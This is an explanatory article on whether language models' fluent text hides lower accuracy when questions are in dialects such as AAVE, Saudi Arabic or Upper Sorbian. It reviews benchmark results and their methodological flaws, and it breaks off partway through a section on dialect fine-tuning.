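# Fluency and accuracy in language models: whether fluent text shows surface learning, and how to tell

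## What do fluency, accuracy and surface learning mean?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next and writes by choosing one such piece after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. They write fluently in many languages and dialects, but some of what they write is wrong. One explanation is surface learning, the idea that models learn the vocabulary, word order and style of language more readily than its meaning.

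In late 2024, Lin, Mao and colleagues tested OpenAI's model GPT-4o on the same problems in standard English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), the dialect of many Black Americans (*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*). One problem was to work out how many more films than books there are in a series of 8 books and 10 films. The answer is 2, but the problem also includes two irrelevant numbers, the 19 books somebody has already read and the 61 films they have watched. GPT-4o ignored such numbers when the problems were in standard English, but in AAVE they disrupted its reasoning. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found lower accuracy on AAVE questions in every model family she tested, including the newer GPT-5.5.

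A user can't easily tell from a model's prose that its answers have become less accurate. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) told seven models to explain their answers in standard English, whatever the question's dialect. When the questions switched to African American Vernacular English, GPT-4's accuracy in the humanities fell from 80.4% to 68.7%. Its explanations stayed the same length on average and scored as easier to read on a formula based on syllable counts and sentence length.

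Fluency is how natural and well formed a text is for the variety of language it is written in, regardless of its content. Accuracy is the share of answers whose content is correct. An answer can be clumsy but correct, or fluent but wrong, so a tester has to measure the two separately.

### How a model learns from text

Before a model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into chunks called tokens. A common word is often a single token. In one of Yang's examples, the tokenizer might keep "building" as one token but split "buildin'", a spelling that reflects how some speakers pronounce the word, into "build", "in" and the apostrophe.

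In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, developers run the model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next more probable.

The loss measures the size of the model's error. At a single position, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, in units called nats. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats, one with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens, so a text made of just these three would have a loss of 1.80, most of it due to the token with probability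 0.01.

Yang found that, across nine models, surprisal was about 0.56 nats per token higher on the AAVE versions of a set of reasoning questions than on the standard versions. Since e^0.56 is roughly 1.75, the models typically gave the actual next token a probability lower by that factor.

Suppose a half-trained model is predicting the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". It gives "is" a probability of 0.3, because it puts too much probability on "are", and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.3, because it puts too much on "Sydney". The first weakness is in grammar and the second in geography, but each adds 1.20 nats to the loss, and training corrects both in the same way. Nothing in the text or the loss marks one token as form (the observable side of language: spelling, words, grammar, style) and the other as meaning (what a text says, including what follows from it and what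 would make it true). Any difference in how the model treats the two therefore has to arise from training. There is some reason to suspect that it would, because verbs agree with their subjects in nearly every sentence, while very few sentences mention the capital of Australia.

The loss also rewards matching what people wrote, even when it is incorrect. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, presents this as a likely part of why models accept faulty grammar, but does not test the explanation. According to the paper, some errors are so common in ordinary writing that a model that has learned the statistics of that writing will treat them as normal. The same presumably applies to popular falsehoods.

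After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller, chosen data, such as good answers to questions or human ratings of the model's own answers. Each rating covers a whole answer, so it too reflects both its wording and its content.

Loss-like measures can also serve as a rough gauge of fluency. Yang reports that switching questions to AAVE lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points but changed the cross-entropy of the generated text (the same kind of quantity as the loss) by less than 0.03 nats. Fluency therefore appears steady while accuracy falls. However, the measure comes from the model's own probabilities, and a model may well assign high probability to its own bad habits. The measure can rule out gibberish, but it can't replace the judgment of readers who know the dialect.

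### Dialects and parallel questions

A dialect is a variety of a language that belongs to a region or a social group. *Trans-EnV* (2025) gives Scottish and Irish English as regional examples. Standard American English (SAE) is also a dialect by this definition. Schools and government support it, and researchers have written most of the tests for language models in it.

Dialects have their own grammars, which are as regular as that of the standard language. In African American Vernacular English (AAVE), also called African American English, "he be in his house" means that he is usually there, which standard English needs an adverb to express. In "He don't have no camera", the verb and the noun phrase are both negated, as in Spanish, and the negatives do not cancel out. "We better than before" omits a form of "to be" that standard English requires. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may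 accept "He be working" as valid but still explain it as a relaxed version of the standard sentence, which loses the habitual meaning. Whether a text is fluent therefore depends on the variety it is judged in, and a perfectly fluent AAVE sentence can break the rules of standard English.

To find out whether dialect affects accuracy, researchers use parallel items, which present the same question in two varieties of a language. Keeping the meaning the same is difficult because rewriting a question can change it. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rewrite their questions, and in one about a programming topic, "is true" became "hold weight". When the question was translated back, the phrase became "is significant". In a check of 100 questions, they judged that 93.7% kept their meaning after being rewritten and translated back.

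Human rewriters can also introduce errors. Lin and colleagues give an example of a mistake by GPT-4o on a word problem in which a man sells 4 fewer apple pies on Saturday than on Sunday. The AAVE version then says he sold "15 more boxes of apple pie" on Sunday. GPT-4o took this to mean 15 more than on Saturday, which contradicts the first figure, but many human readers would interpret it the same way. A wrong answer to an item like this may be due more to the item's wording than to the model's ability.

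### Formal and functional competence

Using language correctly and getting the answer right are different skills, and the most widely used names for them come from cognitive science. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) defines formal linguistic competence as the abilities needed to produce and understand a given language, including knowing which strings could be words, which words fit which slots, and how words combine into sentences. Functional competence is the use of language in the world, along with abilities not specific to language, such as reasoning, knowing facts, tracking a situation, and social sense.

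Mahowald and colleagues illustrate formal competence with the sentence "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", in which the verb has to agree with "dogs" rather than the nearer singular noun "bedroom". An example for functional competence is "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". A model told that the syntax has improved should conclude that the semantics has improved too. Mahowald and colleagues report that models could fail to draw inferences of this sort even when they used the construction correctly.

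The standard test of formal competence is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, of which a competent model should find one more probable. "The truck has clearly tipped over" is English and "The truck has ever tipped over" is not. The tester computes the probability of each sentence and gives the model a point if the good one wins, so that guessing earns 50%. Most of the wording is common to both sentences, which keeps the topic and nearly all the vocabulary out of the comparison. On a large collection of such pairs called BLiMP, a model with about as much training text as a child might hear scored 86%, against 89% for people. (Parallel items turn this logic around. There the wording may change a great deal and the answer should stay put.)

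A high fluency score reflects only part of what a good speaker can do. *M-GATE* found that models were much better at producing fluent text in many languages than at spotting the subtle mistakes that an educated native speaker would catch.

The case for separating the two competences rests on evidence from people. Brain scans show a network of areas that responds when someone reads or hears sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or logic. Some patients who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess and do sums. This evidence undermines the inference from "good at language" to "good at thought", which we make because we are used to fluent speakers who can think. It does not establish that a language model has any such division inside it, since a model learns everything through text. Mahowald and colleagues point out that the complaint that a model which reasons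 badly must be a bad model of language is the contrapositive of that inference, and so logically equivalent to it. A critic who rejects the inference therefore has to give up the complaint as well.

In April 2024, they judged that models had close to human-level formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. The models they assessed are now several generations old, but the distinction between formal and functional competence does not depend on that judgment. They also cautioned that claims about a model's reasoning are often about a fine-tuned model, so its success at reasoning may be due in good part to something other than next-token prediction.

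*Formal* competence covers more than *form*. Mahowald and colleagues include in it the meanings of words and the way those meanings combine in a sentence, while they class general knowledge of the world as functional competence. Anyone who accepts that a model has full formal competence therefore accepts that it has learned some meaning.

### Three claims about surface learning

"Models only learn the surface" can mean at least three things, and people often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

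The boldest is *surface only*: models represent form and no meaning. Many people attach this view to the phrase "stochastic parrot", and it draws on an argument that text by itself cannot supply meaning. If the claim is true, every success on a test of meaning has a shortcut behind it, and the score should sink to chance once the test-maker removes the shortcut. This does happen. Mahowald and colleagues describe models that judge one sentence to follow from another just because the two share words, and whose performance can collapse when the overlap goes. But the claim covers all meaning in all models, so such failures, however many, cannot prove it, whereas a single success with the shortcuts properly closed off would sink it. (Closing them off is the hard part.)

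*Surface first* is the claim that models learn form earlier than meaning, or from less data, though the finished model may have plenty of both. To test it, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. If the claim is right, scores on grammatical minimal pairs should level off while scores on tests of content are still rising. This comparison is fair only if the content items are not simply harder.

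*Surface reliance* means that a trained model's answer depends on wording even when the meaning stays the same. If a model has it, its answers to parallel items should differ, for better or worse. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used grammatical rules to rewrite multiple-choice exam questions. Google's small Gemma 2B model scored 34.1% on one set in standard English and 34.2% in African American English. Yet in African American English it missed 15.6% of the questions it had got right in standard English, so it must have gained about as many correct answers on other questions. Much of this is probably guesswork, since the scores are so close to chance, but an average can still hide many changed answers. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) therefore reports a "harmful-flip rate", the share of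 items that a model gets right in the standard variety and wrong in the dialect, and cautions that a small gap between scores may only mean poor performance in both.

The surface-only claim implies the surface-reliance claim, because a model with only wording to go on must base its answers on it. The reverse doesn't follow, since people who understand what they read can still get a strangely worded question wrong.

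A fall in accuracy on dialect questions is direct evidence of surface reliance, provided that the rewriting kept the meaning. It is weak and mixed evidence on the surface-only claim. With no special prompting, GPT-4o solved 83.2% of the standard problems that Lin and colleagues set and 71.6% of the AAVE versions. Anyone who holds the surface-only claim has to explain the 71.6% as well as the drop. They could point out that the rewriters left numbers, names and units unchanged, so part of the surface carried over. The drop is very little evidence on the surface-first claim, because that claim is about what happens during training and the drop was measured in a finished model.

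The drop may also have a cause other than surface learning. AAVE is probably rare in training text, so a model may misread the question because it never properly learned the dialect's grammar, which would be a gap in its knowledge of form.

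## How far does accuracy fall when a question is asked in a dialect?

Researchers usually take an existing test in standard English, rewrite its questions in a dialect, and keep the original answer key. They report falls in accuracy ranging from zero to more than 46 percentage points. Much of that range comes from how they produced the dialect text, and less from differences between models.

### How a parallel test works

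The most careful test of this kind is ReDial, by Lin and colleagues, which has 1,216 pairs of problems in standard English and AAVE. In one pair, John wants to go on a school trip that costs $300. The school has agreed to pay half and he already has $50, so he still needs $100. In the standard version, John "has applied for help from the school". In AAVE, "He done ask the school fo' help", where "done" marks a completed action. "How much money is John missing" becomes "How much money John be missin'". The name, the sums and the answer stay the same, so a model that solves only the standard version presumably fails the AAVE version because of its wording.

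Thirteen AAVE speakers rewrote the problems, and those who rewrote the coding problems had a computer science background. The speakers edited one another's work to make it sound natural, and people who do not speak the dialect then checked that the essential information was still there.

The rewriters rewrote the instructions in AAVE as well as the problems, which makes the scores a little harder to interpret. In one coding problem, GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general remark rather than an instruction to give the function that name. A program with the wrong function name can fail its automatic tests even if its logic is sound. Some apparent reasoning errors on AAVE prompts may therefore be missed instructions about format.

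The 13 models that Lin and colleagues tested solved, on average, 59.7% of the standard problems and 52.9% of the AAVE versions. Accuracy therefore fell by 6.8 percentage points, or 11.4% relative to the score on the standard problems. Papers on dialect use both measures, often with the same "%" sign. Falls below are in percentage points unless marked as relative.

Pan and colleagues also measured the fall a third way, using only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. On these, African American and Singaporean English lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and by 7 to 20 points on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. This method makes the fall look larger because accuracy on the selected questions starts at 100% and can only go down. For example, a model that guesses at random among four options would get a quarter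 of the selected questions right in dialect, a fall of 75 points, even though its accuracy on the full set would be 25% in both standard English and dialect.

### How large is the fall?

Four other studies used the same design with software-generated text. In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 12 tests in AAVE and in Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Colloquial Singaporean English. *Trans-EnV* covers 38 varieties of English, of which 18 are dialects and 20 imitate learners from ten first-language backgrounds at two levels of skill. One model applied grammatical features one at a time to each sentence, and another checked that the meaning had not changed.

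Zhou and colleagues gave their rewriting model a prompt with 11 grammatical features of AAVE. In *That Ain't Right*, Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used an online converter for AAVE and a translation model for West African Pidgin English. A speaker of the dialects reviewed the questions.

| Study | Questions | Models include | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1,216 | o1-preview, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.8 |
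| Gupta and colleagues | up to 8,377 per dialect | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o1 | 4.2 to 5.9, depending on the dialect |
| *Trans-EnV* | six existing tests | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini | dialects: 1.3 (knowledge), 4.7 (reasoning); learner English: 10.9 and 22.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4,183 | GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 | 3.8 (logic puzzles), 7.3 (science), 10.3 (humanities), 11.0 (social science) |
| Coggins and colleagues | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Grok 2 | AAVE: from a rise of 1 to a fall of 3; Pidgin: 8 to 13 |

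The figures for Zhou and colleagues are averages over the seven models in their results table. In their text, they report relative falls of 15.5% for social science and 18.2% for the humanities. The table supports the first figure, but the fall for the humanities calculated from it is only about 15.6%.

Coggins and colleagues found no statistically significant fall for AAVE, but their sample was too small to rule one out. With 100 questions and error rates near 50%, the standard error of each score is about 5 points, so their result is consistent with either no fall or the 6.8-point fall in *ReDial*. For Pidgin, errors rose from 54% to 64% with GPT-4o-mini and from 56% to 69% with Grok 2, and both rises were significant in their tests. It is debatable whether Pidgin belongs in this comparison, since *Trans-EnV* excludes English-based pidgins and creoles on the grounds that they have diverged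 enough from English to count as separate languages.

Two studies, one by Zhou and colleagues and the other *Trans-EnV*, tested models on MMLU questions in AAVE and got very different results. GPT-4 Turbo lost between 7.6 and 14.2 points in Zhou and colleagues' study, depending on the subject. In *Trans-EnV*, GPT-4o-mini lost 1.2 points, which was also the average over all seven models. GPT-4o-mini scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo in standard English, so greater ability is unlikely to explain its smaller loss.

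A more likely explanation is how much of each question the researchers changed. Zhou and colleagues used a prompt that listed 11 dialect features to apply wherever they fitted. The *Trans-EnV* procedure applied fewer than two features per MMLU question on average across its dialects, and left more than a quarter of the questions unchanged. Accuracy apparently falls by a point or two after a light rewrite and can fall by ten after a heavy one. None of the five studies used questions that real dialect speakers had asked a chatbot, so it is hard to say which figure is closer to what those speakers experience.

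### Which tasks suffer most?

The two studies also disagree about which questions suffer most. Zhou and colleagues found the largest falls in the social sciences and humanities and the smallest on logic puzzles. According to *Trans-EnV*, dialect harms reasoning more than knowledge. However, that conclusion depends on a single test, WinoGrande, in which the solver decides which of two nouns fits a blank in a sentence. Averaged over models and dialects, accuracy on WinoGrande fell by 10.9 points. The falls on the other two reasoning tests were similar to those on the knowledge tests. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 0.7 on HellaSwag, where the solver picks the most likely continuation of a text, compared with 0.9 on ARC, a set of science exam questions.

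EnDive includes WSC, a test similar to WinoGrande that asks which noun a pronoun refers to. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.1% on WSC in standard English and 66.0% in AAVE. This drop accounts for most of the model's average fall of 3.2 points in AAVE across all 12 tests. Without WSC, the average fall is 1.3 points. The model scored slightly higher in AAVE on GSM8K and one of the two coding tests.

Models may find pronouns in dialect unusually hard. But these questions depend on one small word or gap, and a rewrite that drops or moves it makes the question impossible to answer. Software did the rewriting in both benchmarks.

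ReDial provides better evidence because people did the rewriting. The models had most trouble with scheduling problems, where the solver has to notice which steps can overlap. In one problem, the solver must find the shortest time in which somebody can go fishing for the first time. They drive to a shop (10 minutes), compare fishing poles (30), buy a pole and some bait (5 each), drive to a lake (20) and rent a boat (15). The two purchases can happen at once, so the answer is 80 minutes.

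GPT-4o solved 78.3% of the scheduling problems in standard English and 31.2% in AAVE. Over the whole benchmark, it solved 141 fewer problems in AAVE, and 113 of those were scheduling problems. When Lin and colleagues added an instruction to think step by step, GPT-4o solved 76.2% of the scheduling problems in standard English and 66.2% in AAVE, and its drop in accuracy over the whole benchmark shrank from 11.6 points to 4.3. The model could evidently read most of the AAVE versions, but without the instruction it probably didn't work through them carefully enough.

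The gap is far larger when the question is about the dialect's own vocabulary. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested whether models could define words from the German dialect of Mainz. On average they got 4.24% right, against 86.89% for English words. The two lists contain different words, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the result suggests a difficulty with dialect vocabulary that parallel tests mostly leave out. The ReDial rewriters left names, numbers and technical details unchanged, so a solver could often manage without knowing a particular dialect word.

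### How much of the fall comes from damaged questions?

*Trans-EnV* reports maximum falls in accuracy of 12.5 percentage points for dialects and 46.3 percentage points for learner English, both on WinoGrande. The paper writes these figures with a percent sign.

The 46.3-point fall was Gemini 2.5 Pro's, from 91.1% in standard English to an average of 44.8% over the ten varieties that imitate beginners. WinoGrande offers two answers, so a model could score 50% by guessing, yet all seven models averaged below 50% on learner English. Difficult English alone would be unlikely to cause this. More likely, many of the sentences no longer had a clear answer, and the models declined to choose or gave a reply that the scoring program could not match to either option.

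A maths problem from another of the tests shows how this can happen. It begins with Joe having twice as many cars as Robert. The rewriting model, imitating learners who leave out prepositions, produced "Joe has twice many car Robert". A patient reader might recover the comparison, but the rest of the problem lost words in the same way.

The second model was supposed to catch such cases, but when people checked a sample of its decisions, only 83.6% of the rewrites it had accepted kept their meaning. In a separate check, annotators judged 23 of 25 rewrites by the same rewriting model to be valid. A question typically goes through two or more rewrites, and any of them can change its meaning.

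The 12.5 figure is more reliable, because the dialect rewrites were lighter and scores stayed well above chance. It is an average over 18 dialects, so some falls were larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.0% on WinoGrande in the dialect of southeast England and 68.3% in the Newfoundland dialect. The Newfoundland score may reflect damaged sentences as well as any difficulty with the dialect.

Gupta and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 120 of their rewrites for faithfulness to the original, and the average score was 6.34 out of 7. Even so, some of the errors they attribute to the models look like faults in the questions. For example, they rewrote "Does he work on Mondays?" as "He don't work on Mondays, right?" and kept "No" as the correct answer, so a model that answered "Yes" got no credit. But the rewrite turned a neutral question into a negative one. If the man has Mondays off, "yes"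 is a good reply to the dialect version because it confirms what the speaker said.

The benchmark's published results also contain errors. In the table for o1, one of the 12 rows repeats another, and two more are identical to rows in the table for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The largest fall that the paper highlights is 12.37 points, for GPT-4o-mini in Indian English, but the model's scores on the separate tests imply a fall of about 3 points.

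EnDive's standard-English baseline may also be wrong. In the comparison with AAVE, the standard-English scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step prompting are within 0.8 points of one another on each of the 12 tests, while their AAVE scores differ by as much as 23 points. Three companies built these models separately, so such a close match in standard English alone is very unlikely to be a coincidence. An error in the baseline would distort every fall measured from it. EnDive is therefore weak evidence on the size of the gap, and ReDial deserves the most weight, even though it covers only one dialect.

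### Are reasoning models more robust?

Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. The only one that Lin and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, lost 2.6 points of accuracy, falling from 89.2% to 86.6%. GPT-4o lost 11.6 points, but only 4.3 when told to think step by step, so most of o1-preview's advantage seems to come from writing out the working, which an ordinary model can also do.

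In AAVE, o1-preview solved 32 fewer problems overall than in standard English, and 23 of those appear to be logic problems. The paper's results table labels them as maths, but the category scores add up to the reported totals only if the maths and logic labels are swapped. On coding, the model did slightly better in AAVE.

*Trans-EnV* also reports that reasoning models are more robust, but its results give this only limited support. In the dialects, the reasoning model o4-mini lost 2.2 points on GSM8K, while the ordinary model GPT-4o-mini lost 2.5. On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, o4-mini lost 2.7 points and GPT-4o-mini lost 0.5. o4-mini's average also benefits from a strange result on HellaSwag, where it scored 79.4% in standard English and 86.0% in dialect, which suggests that something went wrong in the standard run.

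On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, o4-mini's score fell from 91.5% to 74.9% when the prompts were in AAVE. None of the other three models lost more than 5 points. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, is also a reasoning model, and it lost 3.9 points.

Model size doesn't reliably predict how far accuracy falls either. In ReDial, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters lost 6.6 points, while the version with 8 billion lost 0.9 and was the only model without a statistically significant fall. The smaller model's accuracy had less room to fall, since it solved only 2.5% of the scheduling problems even in standard English.

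Many of these results come from older models. Lin and colleagues ran their tests between September and December 2024, and Zhou and colleagues used models from that period or earlier. The newest models in the five studies are Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, from 2025. On AAVE questions in *Trans-EnV*, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.7 points on MMLU, 1.1 on GSM8K and 0.7 on ARC, and gained 0.3 on TruthfulQA. These losses are small, but the questions were only lightly rewritten. Yang still found a gap in 2026 with GPT-5.5.

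*DialectLLM* (2026) reports that 17 models, including Claude Opus 4.1, struggled to identify dialects of English or to write in them. This doesn't show that the models misunderstand questions asked in those dialects, since many people can understand a speaker without being able to place the accent. The paper nevertheless argues that a model cannot reliably understand a request if it cannot tell whether the user is writing Canadian, Nigerian or Philippine English. Testing that claim requires parallel items, which ask the same question in different dialects.

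### What do these tests leave unmeasured?

All five studies vary the dialect of the question and score whether the answer is right. None scores how fluent the answer is, or asks for answers in dialect and grades those. The studies can therefore show that accuracy falls, but not that fluency stays the same.

Zhou and colleagues scored the readability of the models' explanations on a scale from 0 to 100, where scores below 50 correspond to college-level reading. All seven models wrote explanations that were easier to read when the question was in AAVE, by 4.6 to 11.2 points. On average, six of the seven wrote at college level for standard questions, but only two did for AAVE questions. Since the explanations were in standard English either way, the question's dialect affected the style of the answer as well as its accuracy. Simpler prose isn't less fluent, though, and many readers would prefer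 it.

Scoring answers as right or wrong also does not distinguish questions a model misread from questions it understood but did not know the answer to. Coggins and colleagues noticed that the models' replies rarely gave any sign that they had not understood a question. In one Pidgin question about NASA, a model took "Chai", a West African interjection, for the name of a scientist.

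## Are answers written in a dialect fluent, correct or both?

Researchers can score a model's answer in a dialect for both language and content. Some answers read well but are wrong, and others are correct but clumsily worded.

An answer can also be fluent and correct but in the wrong variety of the language. For example, a user might write in Egyptian Arabic and the model might reply in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in newspapers and schools. Some studies count this as a failure of fluency, which makes their results harder to interpret.

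### Misread idioms in Saudi Arabic

*Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for which native Saudi speakers wrote 31 questions in Saudi dialect, mostly about idioms and everyday expressions. In one, a brother says what literally means "blue the grocery and come". The word for the colour can also be a command to hurry, so he is asking for a quick trip to the shop. A model that has learned only the standard meaning could write a grammatical explanation that is entirely wrong.

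The Saudi experts divided each correct answer into points and weighted each one before they saw any model's answer. Scorers then added up the points an answer earned, subtracted penalties for errors it introduced, and divided the result by the maximum. For example, an answer that earned 12 of 20 points but lost 5 to penalties would score 35%. Penalties can push a score below zero, which happened to three of the four models on a question about a metaphor from the Hijaz, in western Saudi Arabia.

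The four recent models tested, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, had average scores from 42.7% to 53.1%. The scores are low partly because the experts revised or discarded any question that a model answered perfectly in a trial, so the scores don't show how often a model would fail in an ordinary conversation with a Saudi user.

The scorers recorded 466 errors of nine types, which the table groups by whether they concern content or language.

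| What went wrong | Error types | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | omission (84), hallucination (52), cultural misattribution (16) | 152 | 32.6% |
| Content or language | ambiguous framing | 174 | 37.3% |
| Language or presentation | formatting (47), language mixing (21), garbled script (1) | 69 | 14.8% |
| Off the task | irrelevant addition (63), ignored instruction (8) | 71 | 15.2% |

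Ambiguous framing was more than three times as common as hallucination, which covers invented information and confident false statements. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues conclude that the models are fluent enough to avoid obvious fabrication, but not competent enough to preserve the tone and social force of what people say.

The figures only partly support this conclusion. The label "ambiguous framing" covers misleading explanations but also the wrong register, such as formal language where a Saudi speaker would be informal. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues give the example of an idiom explained in grammatically perfect standard Arabic. Such an explanation could be completely correct, so some of these 174 errors may be correct answers in unsuitable language. The scorers labelled answers that drifted into standard Arabic separately, as "language mixing", and the boundary between the two labels is unclear.

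The 152 content errors are better evidence that the answers were wrong. The study didn't score fluency separately, so it doesn't establish that the wrong answers were fluent, though many probably were. The scorers never marked GPT-5.6 down for language mixing or garbled script, yet it earned only about half of the available points.

### Correct facts in poor Upper Sorbian

The opposite pattern appears in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* by Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026). They gave models short records, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and asked for natural sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian. Upper Sorbian is a language, not a dialect, with about 25,000 speakers in Germany. It presents a similar difficulty because it is closely related to Czech and Slovak, but models have seen much less of it.

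Another model, Kimi K3, rated each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for fluency. A faithful text stated everything in the record and nothing else. Fluency meant how natural the text sounded, and Kimi K3 rated it without seeing the full record.

The two largest models, Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, averaged 4.85 for faithfulness in Upper Sorbian but only 3.53 for fluency. In English they averaged 4.97 for faithfulness and about 4.43 for fluency, so switching to Upper Sorbian lowered faithfulness by 0.12 points and fluency by about 0.90.

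Faithfulness is a narrower standard than accuracy. The record supplies the information, so the model does not have to know or work out anything, and it can often copy names and numbers unchanged. About two-thirds of the records were deliberately false or fictional. One dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and when Llama 4 Scout wrote the true date, 1620, that counted as an error. The result shows that large models can pass on information in a language they write poorly, but not that they could answer questions correctly in it.

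The fluency score is also less certain than the faithfulness score. None of the people who checked Kimi K3's ratings spoke Upper Sorbian. They were native or near-native speakers of Czech and Slovak, which are similar enough to it for them to check the facts. Kimi K3 rated fluency more strictly than they did, by half a point on average, and the gap varied by language.

The checkers did know Czech and Slovak, and a comparison between those two languages supports the same pattern. When models wrote about Czech facts in Slovak, or Slovak facts in Czech, faithfulness fell by 0.03 points and fluency by 0.29.

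Small models averaged only 1.43 for faithfulness in Upper Sorbian, but the instructions for rating faithfulness also penalised text in the wrong language. A model that stated every fact correctly in Czech could still receive a low score, so the average doesn't necessarily mean that small models got nearly all the facts wrong.

### The right answer in the wrong variety

*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' ability to choose an answer in dialect with their ability to write one. Native speakers revised 3,471 short dialogues about customs in 13 Arab countries and translated them from standard Arabic into the local dialect.

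MBZUAI's *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding* (2026) describes a test scene in which a man carries an incense burner among the guests at an Emirati wedding. The right explanation is that he is perfuming the guests to honour them, and the wrong ones are that he is disinfecting the hall or staging a folk performance. Given three possible replies to each dialogue, GPT-5 chose the right one 94.3% of the time in standard Arabic and 94.8% in dialect.

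The researchers also asked models to write the next line of a dialogue in a named dialect. GPT-5, which was also the judge, rated its own lines 0.956 out of 1 for quality. But GlotLID, a program that identifies languages, matched only 45.4% of them to the right country's dialect, and none of the lines meant to be Emirati. MBZUAI reports this zero without qualification and concludes that a model trying to write Emirati may produce something that sounds Saudi.

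That zero is probably due mostly to GlotLID's labels. Al Kautsar and colleagues note that GlotLID tended to classify lines meant as Emirati as Najdi, a variety of Saudi Arabic, or as general Gulf Arabic, even when they were plainly colloquial and plausible for the region. Every model in their country tables scored zero for the Emirates, Libya, Sudan and Yemen, regardless of how well it wrote. When GlotLID only had to identify the region, GPT-5 scored 60.9% for the Gulf and 92.9% for North Africa. The study therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 can't write Emirati.

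The translation results are more informative, because GPT-5 rated each translation separately for meaning, fluency and use of the right dialect. The table shows some of its ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for translations from standard Arabic.

| Translation | Meaning preserved | Fluency | Right dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, into Yemeni | 4.93 | 4.37 | 3.52 |
| ALLaM-7B, into Algerian | 4.39 | 3.31 | 2.10 |
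| Jais-7B, average of 13 dialects | 4.02 | 3.53 | 1.48 |

All three preserved the meaning much better than they produced the dialect. Jais-7B, a small model built for Arabic, left most of the text in standard Arabic, and changing so little made the meaning easy to preserve. On a scale where 0 is standard Arabic and 1 is fully dialectal, its translations averaged 0.11, while those by native speakers averaged 0.61.

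### Can models write dialect but default to the standard?

A model that replies in standard Arabic may be unable to write the dialect, or it may be able to but rarely do so. In *AL-QASIDA*, Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024) tested nine models in the dialects of eight countries and favour the second explanation. They concluded that the models were "reluctant" to write dialect and that poor fluency was not the cause. "Reluctant" here refers to what the models tend to write, not to any motive.

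The main score multiplies two estimates: how dialectal the text is and how likely it is to belong to the requested country. A text rated 0.9 for dialect and 0.8 for Egyptian would score 0.72. A text in pure standard Arabic would score 0, however well written. When the prompt was in dialect, nearly all scores were below 0.5. When the prompt was in English and named the dialect, only GPT-4o scored above 0.13, and only for half of the dialects.

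The scores correlated closely with how dialectal the text was, at 0.91 for dialect prompts and 0.99 for English ones, so the models were usually replying in standard Arabic rather than in the wrong dialect. One of the researchers needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to reply in Egyptian Arabic.

Robinson and colleagues have three reasons for ruling out poor fluency. Human raters found no perceptible decline in fluency when the models did write dialect. Including a few examples in the prompt also produced more dialect. The base version of Command-R+, which had not been fine-tuned, kept to the user's dialect better than the finished version did. The model had evidently learned some dialect in pretraining, and fine-tuning made it less likely to appear.

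Other results in the paper suggest that ability matters too. The models translated from dialect into English better than from English into dialect. Translations between standard Arabic and dialect were often further from the reference translation than the untranslated source was, which is hard to explain only by a tendency to avoid dialect. The fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 kept to the user's dialect about as well as its base version, so fine-tuning does not always reduce the use of dialect. The fluency ratings only measure how well models write dialect when they use it, and they may have used it mainly where it was easiest.

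Newer models seem to default to the standard language less often, at least when a prompt explicitly asks for dialect. In Al Kautsar and colleagues' study, GPT-5's translations into dialect were as dialectal as those by native speakers, with both averaging 0.61. This does not show how often GPT-5 replies in dialect when the user writes in dialect without asking for a reply in it.

### Dialect features and fluent dialect

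Making a text more dialectal doesn't always make it sound more like a speaker of the dialect. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They first trained the models further on about 20 million tokens of English from around the world, then fine-tuned them on answers that software had converted into one of the three varieties.

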